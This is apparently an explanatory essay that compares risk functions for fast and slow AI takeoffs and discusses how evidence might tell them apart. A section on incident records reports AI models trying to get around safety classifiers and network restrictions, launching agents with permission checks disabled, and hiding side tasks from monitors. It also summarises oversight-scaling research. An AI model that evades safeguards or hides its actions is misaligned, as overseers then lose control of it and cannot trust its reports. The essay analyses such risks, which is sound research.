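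Timing matters somewhat more in a slower takeoff. With a 36-month takeoff period, the best time to start is still month 0 if all knowledge carries over. If half of the knowledge fades and productivity triples, the best time is month 26.1, and waiting until then lowers the risk from 31 to 25 percent.

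## The same fast and slow takeoffs under different risk functions

Suppose capability, C, grows exponentially from 1 to 100, over 48 months in a slow takeoff and 12 months in a fast one. The constants are invented for illustration and do not come from any published model, so the results are not forecasts.

Gan cites the AI Futures Project's forecasts for the time between the Automated Coder and an AI that surpasses top experts. The medians range from 9 to 18 months, and the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. By these forecasts, a 12-month takeoff is ordinary, and a 48-month one is slow but not extreme.

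Calendar-paced safety starts at 1 and gains 2 units a month, so S = 1 + 2t after t months. It reaches 97 by the end of the slow takeoff and 25 by the end of the fast one. Capability-paced safety is always half of capability, so it reaches 50 in both takeoffs.

The comparison uses five rules for risk:

- **Ratio form, state hazard:** 0.01 · C/S a month.
- **Ratio form, step hazard:** 0.05 · C/S for each unit of ln C. Both takeoffs cover 4.6 units.
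- **Gap form, state hazard:** 0.005 · (C − S) a month, or zero when S exceeds C.
- **Gap form, step hazard:** 0.01 · (C − S) for each unit of ln C, or zero when S exceeds C.
- **Threshold form:** catastrophe is certain if S is below a requirement, R, when C reaches 100, and impossible otherwise.

The table gives the probability of catastrophe for every combination, counting risk until C reaches 100. With capability-paced safety, for example, C/S is always 2, so the state hazard in the ratio form is 0.02 a month. The cumulative hazard, H, is then 0.96 over 48 months and 0.24 over 12, which gives probabilities of 62 and 21 percent.

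| Risk function | Calendar-paced, slow | Calendar-paced, fast | Capability-paced, slow | Capability-paced, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, state hazard | 15% | 14% | 62% | 21% |
| Ratio form, step hazard | 7% | 25% | 37% | 37% |
| Gap form, state hazard | 0.3% | 46% | 92% | 48% |
| Gap form, step hazard | 0.06% | 37% | 39% | 39% |
| Threshold, R = 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threshold, R = 90 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
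| Threshold, R = 150 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Threshold, R log-uniform from 10 to 1,000 | 51% | 80% | 65% | 65% |

The useful comparison is between slow and fast takeoffs within a row, because differences between rows depend heavily on constants such as 0.01 and 0.005, which could easily have been larger or smaller.

With calendar-paced safety, the fast takeoff is slightly safer than the slow one in the first row, over three times as dangerous in the second, and about 150 times as dangerous in the third. With capability-paced safety, the fast takeoff is either much safer than the slow one or exactly as dangerous.

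### Why the order changes

Both takeoffs pass through the same capability levels. They can differ only in how long they spend at each level and how much safety they have when they reach it.

The fast takeoff always spends a quarter as long at each capability level as the slow one. With capability-paced safety, both takeoffs also have the same safety stock at each level, so the fast one accumulates a quarter of the slow one's state hazard and the same step hazard. This holds for both the ratio form and the gap form of the risk function.

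If safety is calendar-paced, the fast takeoff reaches each capability level with less safety, so its step hazard is higher wherever more safety would have reduced the danger. Again, this holds whether the modeller uses a gap or a ratio.

The choice between gap and ratio can change which takeoff is safer only when calendar-paced safety is combined with state hazard. In that case the fast takeoff spends less time in danger but also has less protection, so which takeoff is safer depends on how much the missing safety raises the hazard.

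In the ratio form, the fast takeoff's higher hazard and shorter duration nearly cancel. The slow takeoff reaches C = 10 in month 24 with 49 units of safety, and the fast one reaches it in month 6 with 13. The fast takeoff's monthly hazard is 3.8 times as high at that level but lasts a quarter as long, so it accumulates about 94 percent as much hazard there as the slow takeoff.

If safety were exactly proportional to elapsed time, the fast takeoff would have a quarter of the safety but last a quarter as long, and the two effects would cancel. The fast takeoff is slightly less risky because both takeoffs start with one unit of safety, regardless of speed. If both start with 10 units, the fast takeoff's advantage grows, with a risk of 9 percent compared with 12 percent for the slow one.

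The gap form gives a very different result because its hazard is zero whenever safety exceeds capability. At C = 10, this is true of both takeoffs. In the slow takeoff, capability overtakes safety only about 12 days before the end and finishes 3 units ahead. In the fast takeoff, capability overtakes safety after 7.1 months and finishes 75 units ahead. The fast takeoff therefore faces the hazard for longer, 4.9 months against 0.4, even though it is much shorter overall.

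In the threshold form, risk depends only on the final safety stock. With calendar-paced safety, takeoff speed decides the outcome if the requirement is above 25 and no higher than 97. Both takeoffs have enough safety if the requirement is lower, and neither does if it is higher. If the requirement is log-uniform from 10 to 1,000, it has a 29 percent chance of falling in this range, which is the difference between the slow takeoff's 51 percent risk and the fast takeoff's 80 percent.

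### Which results survive different constants

Multiplying the hazard by the same number in both takeoffs never changes which one is safer, but it can hide or exaggerate the difference. With capability-paced safety and state hazard in the ratio form, the risk is 62 percent in the slow takeoff and 21 percent in the fast one. If the hazard were a tenth as high, the risks would be 9 and 2 percent, and if it were ten times as high, they would be almost 100 percent and 91 percent. In all three cases, H is four times as high in the slow takeoff.

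The rate of safety research matters much more. The next table varies how many units calendar-paced safety gains each month, using both forms of state hazard.

| Safety gained per month | Ratio form, slow | Ratio form, fast | Gap form, slow | Gap form, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 38% | 91% | 65% |
| 1 | 27% | 24% | 64% | 59% |
| 2 | 15% | 14% | 0.3% | 46% |
| 4 | 8% | 7% | 0% | 22% |
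| 10 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |

In the ratio form, the fast takeoff is slightly safer at every rate of safety progress. In the gap form, it is safer when safety gains less than about 1.08 units a month, because safety then falls behind in both takeoffs and the slow one spends longer in danger. Between 1.08 and 8.25 units a month, the fast takeoff is more dangerous, because the slow one gives safety time to keep up or nearly keep up. At 8.25 units a month or more, safety keeps up in both, so takeoff speed makes no difference.

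A single risk function can thus make a fast takeoff look safer, more dangerous or harmless. Two modellers who both use the gap form would disagree if one thought safety research was half as productive as the other did.

The result also depends on which speeds are compared. The following table goes back to 2 units of safety a month and varies the length of the takeoff.

| Length of takeoff | Ratio form, state hazard | Gap form, state hazard |
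|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 9% |
| 3 months | 11% | 23% |
| 6 months | 13% | 36% |
| 12 months | 14% | 46% |
| 24 months | 14% | 40% |
| 48 months | 15% | 0.3% |

In the gap form, the risk peaks at about 47 percent for a takeoff of around 15 months. A much faster takeoff leaves little time for state hazard to build up, and a much slower one lets safety keep pace with capability. A modest slowdown could therefore raise the risk. Slowing a 3-month takeoff to 12 months would double it, while slowing a 12-month takeoff to 48 months would remove nearly all of it.

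In the ratio form, the steepness k determines which takeoff is safer. Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 · (C/S)^k a month and safety again gains 2 units a month. When k is 0.5, the slow takeoff carries a risk of 23 percent and the fast takeoff 12 percent. When k is 1, the risks are nearly equal, at 15 percent for the slow takeoff and 14 percent for the fast one. When k is 2, the slow takeoff is safer, with a risk of 8 percent compared with 25 percent for the fast one.

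At the end of the takeoff, C/S is 3.9 times as high in the fast case as in the slow case. With k at 2, this makes the monthly hazard about 15 times as high, which far outweighs the shorter exposure. With k at 0.5, the hazard is only twice as high, so the shorter exposure matters more.

Making the hazard rise faster with capability does not have this effect. If the ratio form used C² instead of C and left S unchanged, both takeoffs would be more dangerous, but the fast one would still be slightly safer. Both takeoffs pass through the same values of C, and changing the exponent multiplies the hazard at each value by the same factor in both.

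Exponential protection, the kind Gan uses, also makes hazard respond strongly to time. Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 · C · e^(−Z) a month and protection, Z, grows by 0.086 a month, the rate Gan derives. The slow takeoff ends with 4.1 units of protection and has a 46 percent risk, while the fast one ends with 1.0 and has a 69 percent risk. If Z grew by only 0.05 a month, the fast takeoff would be slightly safer, with a risk of 80 percent against 83 for the slow one. The two risks are equal when Z grows by about 0.054 a month, a little under two thirds of Gan's rate. Nobody has measured the growth rate well enough to rule out 0.05.

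All these results include risk only until C reaches 100. We can instead count risk until month 48 in both cases, with capability staying at 100 after the fast takeoff ends and calendar-paced safety continuing to grow. In the ratio form with state hazard, the fast takeoff's risk then rises from 14 to 56 percent with calendar-paced safety, compared with 15 percent for the slow takeoff, and from 21 to 62 percent with capability-paced safety, the same as the slow takeoff's. The fast takeoff's advantage in these rows therefore depends on the danger ending when C reaches 100.

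### Similar reversals in Gan's model

Gan finds the same kind of reversal when comparing rules that slow a lab down. One such rule is "compute floors". In the AI Futures Project's example, it reserves 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Gan's version leaves 7.7 percent for capability research, which extends the takeoff from 18 to 30 months.

In the main scenario, this rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 59 percentage points. If safety research produces no knowledge, the same rule raises it by 5.4 points because the lab spends longer at every capability level without gaining extra protection, as in the two-takeoff comparison with state hazard and capability-paced safety.

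Gan proves this for any constant cut in the share of computing power used for capability research, if safety research does nothing and operating AI systems carries some state hazard. The result also holds when safety research produces very little knowledge.

When a rule slows development matters as well. Gan tests a ceiling on the monthly hazard, which slows the lab only when the danger would exceed the limit, and a lag, which makes the lab do its research with an older AI model. Both add most of their delay late in the takeoff, when state hazard is highest. Across ten versions of how safety research works, with each rule adjusted to use a year of delay, the effects on the probability of catastrophe are:

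| Rule | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 15-point fall | 71-point fall |
| Hazard ceiling | 24-point rise | 74-point fall |
| Older research model | 12-point rise | 36-point fall |

Compute floors lower the risk in every version because they move computing power into safety research from the start. The ceiling and the lag can raise the risk because, by the time of a late delay, little danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. A late delay works better if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, or if the danger continues after the takeoff.

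How a modeller adjusts the constants can even reverse a result. Suppose safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes. If the unprotected hazard stays the same, the probability of catastrophe at full speed rises to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. If Gan instead rescales the hazard so that full speed still has a 75 percent risk, the same ceiling raises the risk by 6.6 points.

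Both choices are valid. The first shows what happens if research turns out to be less useful while the dangers stay the same. The second shows what happens if people still judge that full speed carries a 75 percent risk but change their minds about safety research. In both cases, the lab spends a long time near the ceiling, and the total risk is high. Whether that is an improvement depends on how dangerous full speed was in the first place.

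The length of the takeoff can also reverse the direction of the change. When Gan repeats the second calculation with a 36-month takeoff at full speed, the 6.6-point rise becomes a fall of 0.3 points.

### A result that hardly moves

The answers to some questions depend much less on the hazard. One such question comes from Gan's work on where a lab should get extra computing power for safety research.

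In Gan's scenario, the lab gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. A regulator wants more safety research but doesn't want customers to lose more than a set amount of AI services. The regulator can take computing power from customers, which leaves the pace of AI development unchanged, or from capability research, which slows development.

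Slowing capability research has the same two effects as a slower takeoff. The lab has more safety knowledge when it reaches each capability level, but it spends longer at each one. Customers also wait longer for better AI systems and for the computing power that capability research will free up when the takeoff ends.

Gan compares taking computing power from customers with taking it from capability research, based on how much hazard each removes per unit of lost customer services. Taking it from customers removes more when the share of computing power that customers can use after the takeoff is above a "funding threshold" of 63.5 percent. Below the threshold, taking it from capability research removes more.

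If customers can use all the computing power that capability research frees up, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent after the takeoff, so the computing power for extra safety research should come from their share. If they can't use any of what is freed up, their share stays at 45 percent, and the computing power for safety should come from capability research instead.

Gan then changes four assumptions about the hazard, one at a time. After each change, he recalculates how productive safety research must be and rebuilds the hazard to match. The last column gives the probability of catastrophe when customers fund the extra safety research on the best schedule he found, giving up about 2.1 months' worth of their usual services during the takeoff.

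| Assumption changed | Funding threshold | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 51% |
| State hazard is a quarter of the total, not half | 65.3% | 51% |
| State hazard is three quarters of the total | 61.8% | 51% |
| Half of the hazard comes in the second half of the capability range, not three quarters | 63.2% | 51% |
| Nine tenths of the hazard comes in the second half | 63.6% | 51% |
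| A 12-month pause lowers the risk to 30%, not 40% | 64.5% | 43% |
| A 12-month pause lowers the risk to 50% | 62.0% | 58% |
| Full speed carries a 25% risk, not 75% | 63.5% | 14% |

The threshold stays between 61.8 and 65.3 percent, far from both 45 and 95 percent, so the recommendation is the same in every row, but the probability of catastrophe ranges from 14 to 58 percent. Someone who doubts the 75 percent figure could reject Gan's estimates of the danger and still accept his answer about who should pay.

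The threshold is stable partly because taking computing power from capability research or from customers adds the same amount of safety research, which provides most of the reduction in hazard. Taking it from capability research also slows that research, which allows more time for learning but lengthens exposure. In the main scenario, the extra time lowers hazard more than five times as much as the longer exposure raises it, and taking computing power from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking it from customers. This advantage stays between 22 and 28 percent across the tests in the table.

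Multiplying all the hazard by the same number does not change the threshold, because it scales the effects of both sources by the same proportion. The loss of customer services does not depend on the hazard.

Danger that continues after the takeoff has little effect on the funding threshold, though it greatly changes the comparison between the two takeoffs. The threshold rises to at most 66.2 percent, however much of the danger comes later. It is also nearly the same for a 9-month takeoff (60.6 percent) as for a 36-month one (60.9 percent).

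Economic assumptions have much larger effects on the threshold. If capability research starts with 65 percent of the lab's computing power instead of 50 percent, the threshold rises to 97.4 percent, because taking a small amount from it then causes less delay. Changing how quickly extra AI services lose value to customers can move the threshold from 42.9 to 239.9 percent. A threshold above 100 percent means that capability research is the better source of computing power no matter how much customers can use.

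The stability also breaks down if safety research is only a tenth as productive and the unprotected hazard stays the same. The harm from longer exposure then exceeds the benefit of extra learning time. The threshold falls to 38.2 percent, so customers should pay even if they can't use any of the computing power freed after the takeoff.

Gan varies the size, timing and composition of the hazard but keeps the same basic formula. He does not test a gap form, a threshold form or a step hazard that rises more steeply with speed. A sharp threshold in particular could change the answer, because slowing capability research might then either give safety just enough time to reach the required level or have no effect.

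*The Economics of p(doom)* changes the shape of the curve and reports "sharp warnings about existential risk" from both versions. The warnings concern whether to accept a risk of extinction in return for greater wealth, and the size of the possible loss can matter more to that decision than the exact path of the hazard.

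## What evidence could tell the forms apart

Capability and safety effort have both risen over recent years, so a researcher cannot tell from the record whether capability, safety effort or the passage of time changed the risk. Economists call this an identification problem.

Suppose capability (C) and the safety stock (S) both double every year, and the measured hazard rate rises by 41 percent a year. In the power law, where the hazard is proportional to C^ε / S^β, this shows only that ε − β = 0.5. The table gives three pairs of exponents that fit this history perfectly, and what each pair predicts if the safety stock starts to quadruple every year instead.

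| ε | β | Hazard so far | Hazard with faster safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Rises 41% a year | Rises 41% a year |
| 1 | 0.5 | Rises 41% a year | Stays constant |
| 2 | 1.5 | Rises 41% a year | Halves every year |

To tell the three pairs apart, researchers need a period in which the two stocks grow at different rates. Another decade of the same growth would not help, because all three pairs would keep predicting the same hazard.

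Analysts could misread the record of safety work and incidents, because developers do more safety work when they are worried. If companies enlarge their safety teams after every serious incident, large teams and frequent incidents will appear together, and a careless analyst might conclude that safety research causes accidents.

Nobody measures the safety stock, and the catastrophe has not occurred. Three years without a catastrophe would rule out only constant hazard rates above about 0.083 a month, at 95 percent confidence. In Gan's main scenario, the hazard at the start of an unregulated takeoff is 0.0047 a month, about an eighteenth of that.

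### Observations that would separate the forms

To distinguish state hazard from step hazard, an observer needs the pace of new models to change while the amount of use stays the same. Suppose a company releases six models in one year and two in the next, and records 60 incidents in the first year. The number in the second year depends on where the incidents come from:

| Source of incidents | Year with six new models | Year with two new models |
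|---|---|---|
| State hazard | 60 | 60 |
| Step hazard, ζ = 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Step hazard, ζ = 2 | 60 | 7 |

If the company had released six models in both years, all three rows would read 60 and 60.

Repairs complicate the test because, if incidents become rarer in the weeks after a launch, the cause could be a step hazard wearing off or a state hazard falling as engineers fix flaws. Continuing to run an unrepaired copy of the model in a closed environment would help to tell these apart.

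Observing how the odds of failure change when both stocks double would help tell the gap and ratio forms apart. In the earlier example, where C starts at 10 and S at 5, doubling both leaves the odds unchanged in the ratio form but multiplies them by 1.65 in the gap form with k = 0.1.

But a power law in which ε exceeds β by 0.72 would also raise the risk by a factor of about 1.65, as long as the risk was small. A second doubling would distinguish the two forms. The power law would raise the risk by another factor of 1.65, while the gap form would raise it by a factor of 2.72, because the gap would grow by 10 units in the second doubling, compared with 5 in the first.

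The observer would also have to choose the scales for C and S beforehand, because an answer based on money spent might not hold for benchmark scores.

A threshold is easier to look for in a laboratory. Developers could take copies of one model, so that capability is held constant, give each a different amount of safety training, and count each copy's failures. As safety training increased, failures would disappear suddenly if there were a sharp threshold and fall gradually if the curve were smooth.

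However, counting many kinds of failure together can hide a threshold. Suppose an AI model has 100 flaws, and the first disappears after 1 unit of safety work, the second after 2, and so on. The total number of flaws then falls steadily. But if only one of those flaws could lead to catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe would disappear all at once when that flaw did.

The way a test is scored can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. If a model must complete ten steps safely in a row to pass, raising its reliability on each step from 80 to 95 percent increases its pass rate from 11 to 60 percent.

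### Incident records from developers

Some AI companies now publish figures that resemble hazard rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on tests of the model released in July, includes results from monitoring the model's use inside the company. Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, the model's responses to prompts.

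In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gave the same upper limit for Mythos 5.1. This time the behaviour included a few cases in which the model launched other AI agents with their permission checks disabled.

An upper limit is weak evidence about a trend, because the true rate could have risen fiftyfold between the two models, from one in a million to one in 20,000, without changing either published figure.

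Counting by completions also makes it hard to distinguish state hazard from step hazard. If staff use a model ten times as much and the rate per completion stays the same, it will cause ten times as many incidents. If the tasks also get longer, each completion gives the model more opportunities to misbehave. Better monitoring would raise the recorded rate even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

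More capable models may also be better at avoiding detection. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A fall in recorded incidents could therefore mean that models have become either safer or better at hiding what they do.

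These incidents also differ in kind from the catastrophe in the risk models. Anthropic reports that both AI models were trying to finish the user's task, and that it found no sign in its monitoring that they were pursuing goals of their own. The incident rate may therefore be a better measure of excessive persistence than of any tendency to seize power.

### Developers' own risk ratings

Companies also judge the overall risk from their models. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In June 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The July rating for Opus 5, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*, was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". The September rating for Mythos 5.1 was "low rather than very low".

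This looks like rising risk, but nobody can fit a curve to it because the labels have no published probabilities. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and the risk could rise a good deal without leaving the category.

Anthropic attributed the September change in the rating to greater uncertainty, rather than a measured rise in risk, after companies disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. On Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Incidents in other models can reasonably make a company less confident about a new one, but the rating then depends on what the company has learned from those incidents as well as on the new model itself.

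The ratings are not independent of each other either. Anthropic rated Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated as very low risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying alignment properties, so it received the same rating. Treating the two ratings as separate data points would count much of the same judgment twice.

The rating also covers actions that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, which is slightly different from covering the catastrophe itself. Anthropic is concerned that such actions could be taken by AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and conceal it. A 1 percent chance of an action that would raise those odds by 10 percentage points would add only 0.1 percentage points to the total risk.

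### Weaker supervisors and stronger models

Experiments on oversight avoid part of the identification problem, because researchers can choose how much more capable one AI is than another. In "scalable oversight", a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats this as a game between the two and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. It tests the approach on four games, including a debate and one about hidden flaws in code.

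When the overseen system leads its overseer by 400 points in general capability, oversight succeeds 51.7 percent of the time in the debate game but only 9.4 to 13.5 percent of the time in the other three games. Success rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger still. So the same gap in general capability can carry very different risks in different tasks.

Elo ratings do not favour the gap form over the ratio form. By definition, the expected score in chess is a logistic function of the difference in Elo ratings, which is a gap form, and exponentiating the ratings would give a ratio form with the same predictions.

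The study gives a reason to doubt any risk function that uses only the gap or only the ratio. In its framework, skill at a particular oversight task rises with general capability only over a middle range. Below that range a player cannot do the task, and above it the player has little left to improve. A 400-point gap in general capability can therefore matter greatly in the middle range and hardly at all when both players are above it or both are below it.

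Other research also finds that oversight gets harder as the capability gap widens. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which weak language models could judge stronger ones under some conditions, but failed when the gap became too large. This could reflect either a real threshold or a gradual decline in which the researchers drew a line between acceptable and unacceptable performance.

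A modeller can't turn any of these results into a catastrophe rate without knowing how often a real system would try to defeat its supervisors and how much harm it would do if it succeeded. Suppose a system makes one attempt a month and oversight fails 90 percent of the time. The hazard rate is 0.09 a month if one successful attempt in ten leads to catastrophe, but 0.0009 if only one in a thousand does. The supervisor's capability is also only one part of the safety stock, which includes security, laws and everything else that might prevent a disaster.

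### Substitutes for data on AI

Expert probabilities mainly help to set the level of risk. Gan reruns his scenario with a 25, 10 or 5 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, instead of the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, but keeps the shape he assumed for the hazard. Because he scales the hazard and the permitted risk down together, the minimum productivity of safety research that a regulator needs does not change.

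Forecasters could tell us more about the shape of the risk function if we asked them about several takeoff speeds. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an 18-month takeoff at 75 percent. We could then ask what the risk would be if everything, including safety research, happened twice as fast. An answer of 50 percent would imply that all the risk is state hazard, while 75 percent would fit a pure step hazard with ζ = 1. An answer above 75 percent would imply that speed itself makes each advance more dangerous. But neither forecasters nor modellers have observed an AI catastrophe, so the forecasters' answers would mostly reflect the risk function they already believe in.

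Records from older technologies contain many real failures. Airlines log flight hours, so an analyst can compare accidents per hour with accidents soon after airlines introduce a new type of aircraft. Software companies can similarly compare flaws in new code with flaws that attackers find in code already in use.

It is hard to tell which technology AI resembles. The required level of safety would probably flatten if AI is like fire-resistant buildings, but keep rising if it is like computer security. Most of these records also come from failures that engineers could learn from, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about a failure that nobody survives to study.

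Cost-effectiveness estimates can show whether safety spending has diminishing returns. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that it does, and they support the assumption with estimates from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They report an estimate that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over ten years would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe in that period from 1.85 percent by at least 0.1 percentage points. The spending would cost about 0.064 percent of world consumption and reduce the risk by about 5.4 percent.

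If each additional 0.064 percent of consumption removed as much risk as the first, society could eliminate all the risk by giving up about 1.2 percent of consumption. That is hard to believe, so returns probably diminish. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that this conclusion holds if the estimate is correct to within a factor of 1,000. But by their own figures, the argument fails if the estimate is too optimistic by a factor of more than about 85.

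The same numbers give a β of at least 87 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard equation, compared with the 2 they use in their simulation. If β were 87 at every level of spending, giving up 5 percent of consumption would remove 99 percent of the hazard. The first safety measures are probably much cheaper than later ones, which a constant exponent does not capture. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the calculation does not show whether the exponent is constant. It also relies on Shulman and Thornley's judgment of what the spending would achieve.

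### How far to trust the models

With so little evidence, people disagree about how much weight to give these models. Snodin concluded that Aschenbrenner's first draft should move a previously undecided reader only a little towards its main conclusions. He still thought the work valuable, because even weak evidence matters on such an important question. Most research on existential risk makes detailed arguments about particular technologies or political situations, and he would trust a conclusion more if both an argument of that kind and an abstract model supported it.

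A commenter on Aschenbrenner's post was glad someone had worked through the details but complained that other readers were treating a simple model as strong evidence.

Another commenter, replying to Snodin, was more worried about how economists reduce a complicated world to a few numbers before solving the equations. The commenter thought this reduction was usually harder than the mathematics. Many other reductions might lead to different conclusions, so the commenter suggested changing the model until its conclusion fails. A small change can be enough. In the comparison of fast and slow takeoffs, raising k from 1 to 2 in one ratio form made the slow takeoff safer.

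The commenter also feared that readers would remember only the slogan that speeding up progress is probably good even if we don't know its effects. Snodin limits the claim to cases where growth is more or less inevitable and its effect on risk always has the same sign. He adds that the second condition may well be false.

People who reject formal models still rely on assumptions about the risk function. For example, a common argument is that a fast takeoff is dangerous because safety research won't have time to keep up. This is true only if progress in safety depends at least partly on calendar time. If the danger is a state hazard, the missing safety must also add more risk than the shorter exposure removes. Someone who makes the argument only in words may never notice this second assumption.

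Formal models can hide assumptions too, though equations make them easier for critics to find. In their 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that a growing literature studies technological risk in settings where stagnation is perfectly safe.

The Australian minister Andrew Leigh makes a related case for formal analysis in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). He accepts that nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction the way an insurer estimates ordinary risks. But he argues that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would give up a disciplined way to consider how great a loss extinction would be.

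Both sides have a point. A model can show that an argument depends on state hazard, but this does not make state hazard any more likely. A model can also make a guess look like a measurement, since "a 46 percent risk" sounds more certain than "quite dangerous" even when the number comes from invented constants.

How much someone can learn from a model also depends on what they already believe. Snodin gives the example of a person who is certain that dangerous artificial general intelligence will arrive within 20 years, and that economic growth will bring it sooner without speeding up safety work. He thinks that person would probably learn less from a growth model than someone unsure whether safety work would keep pace.
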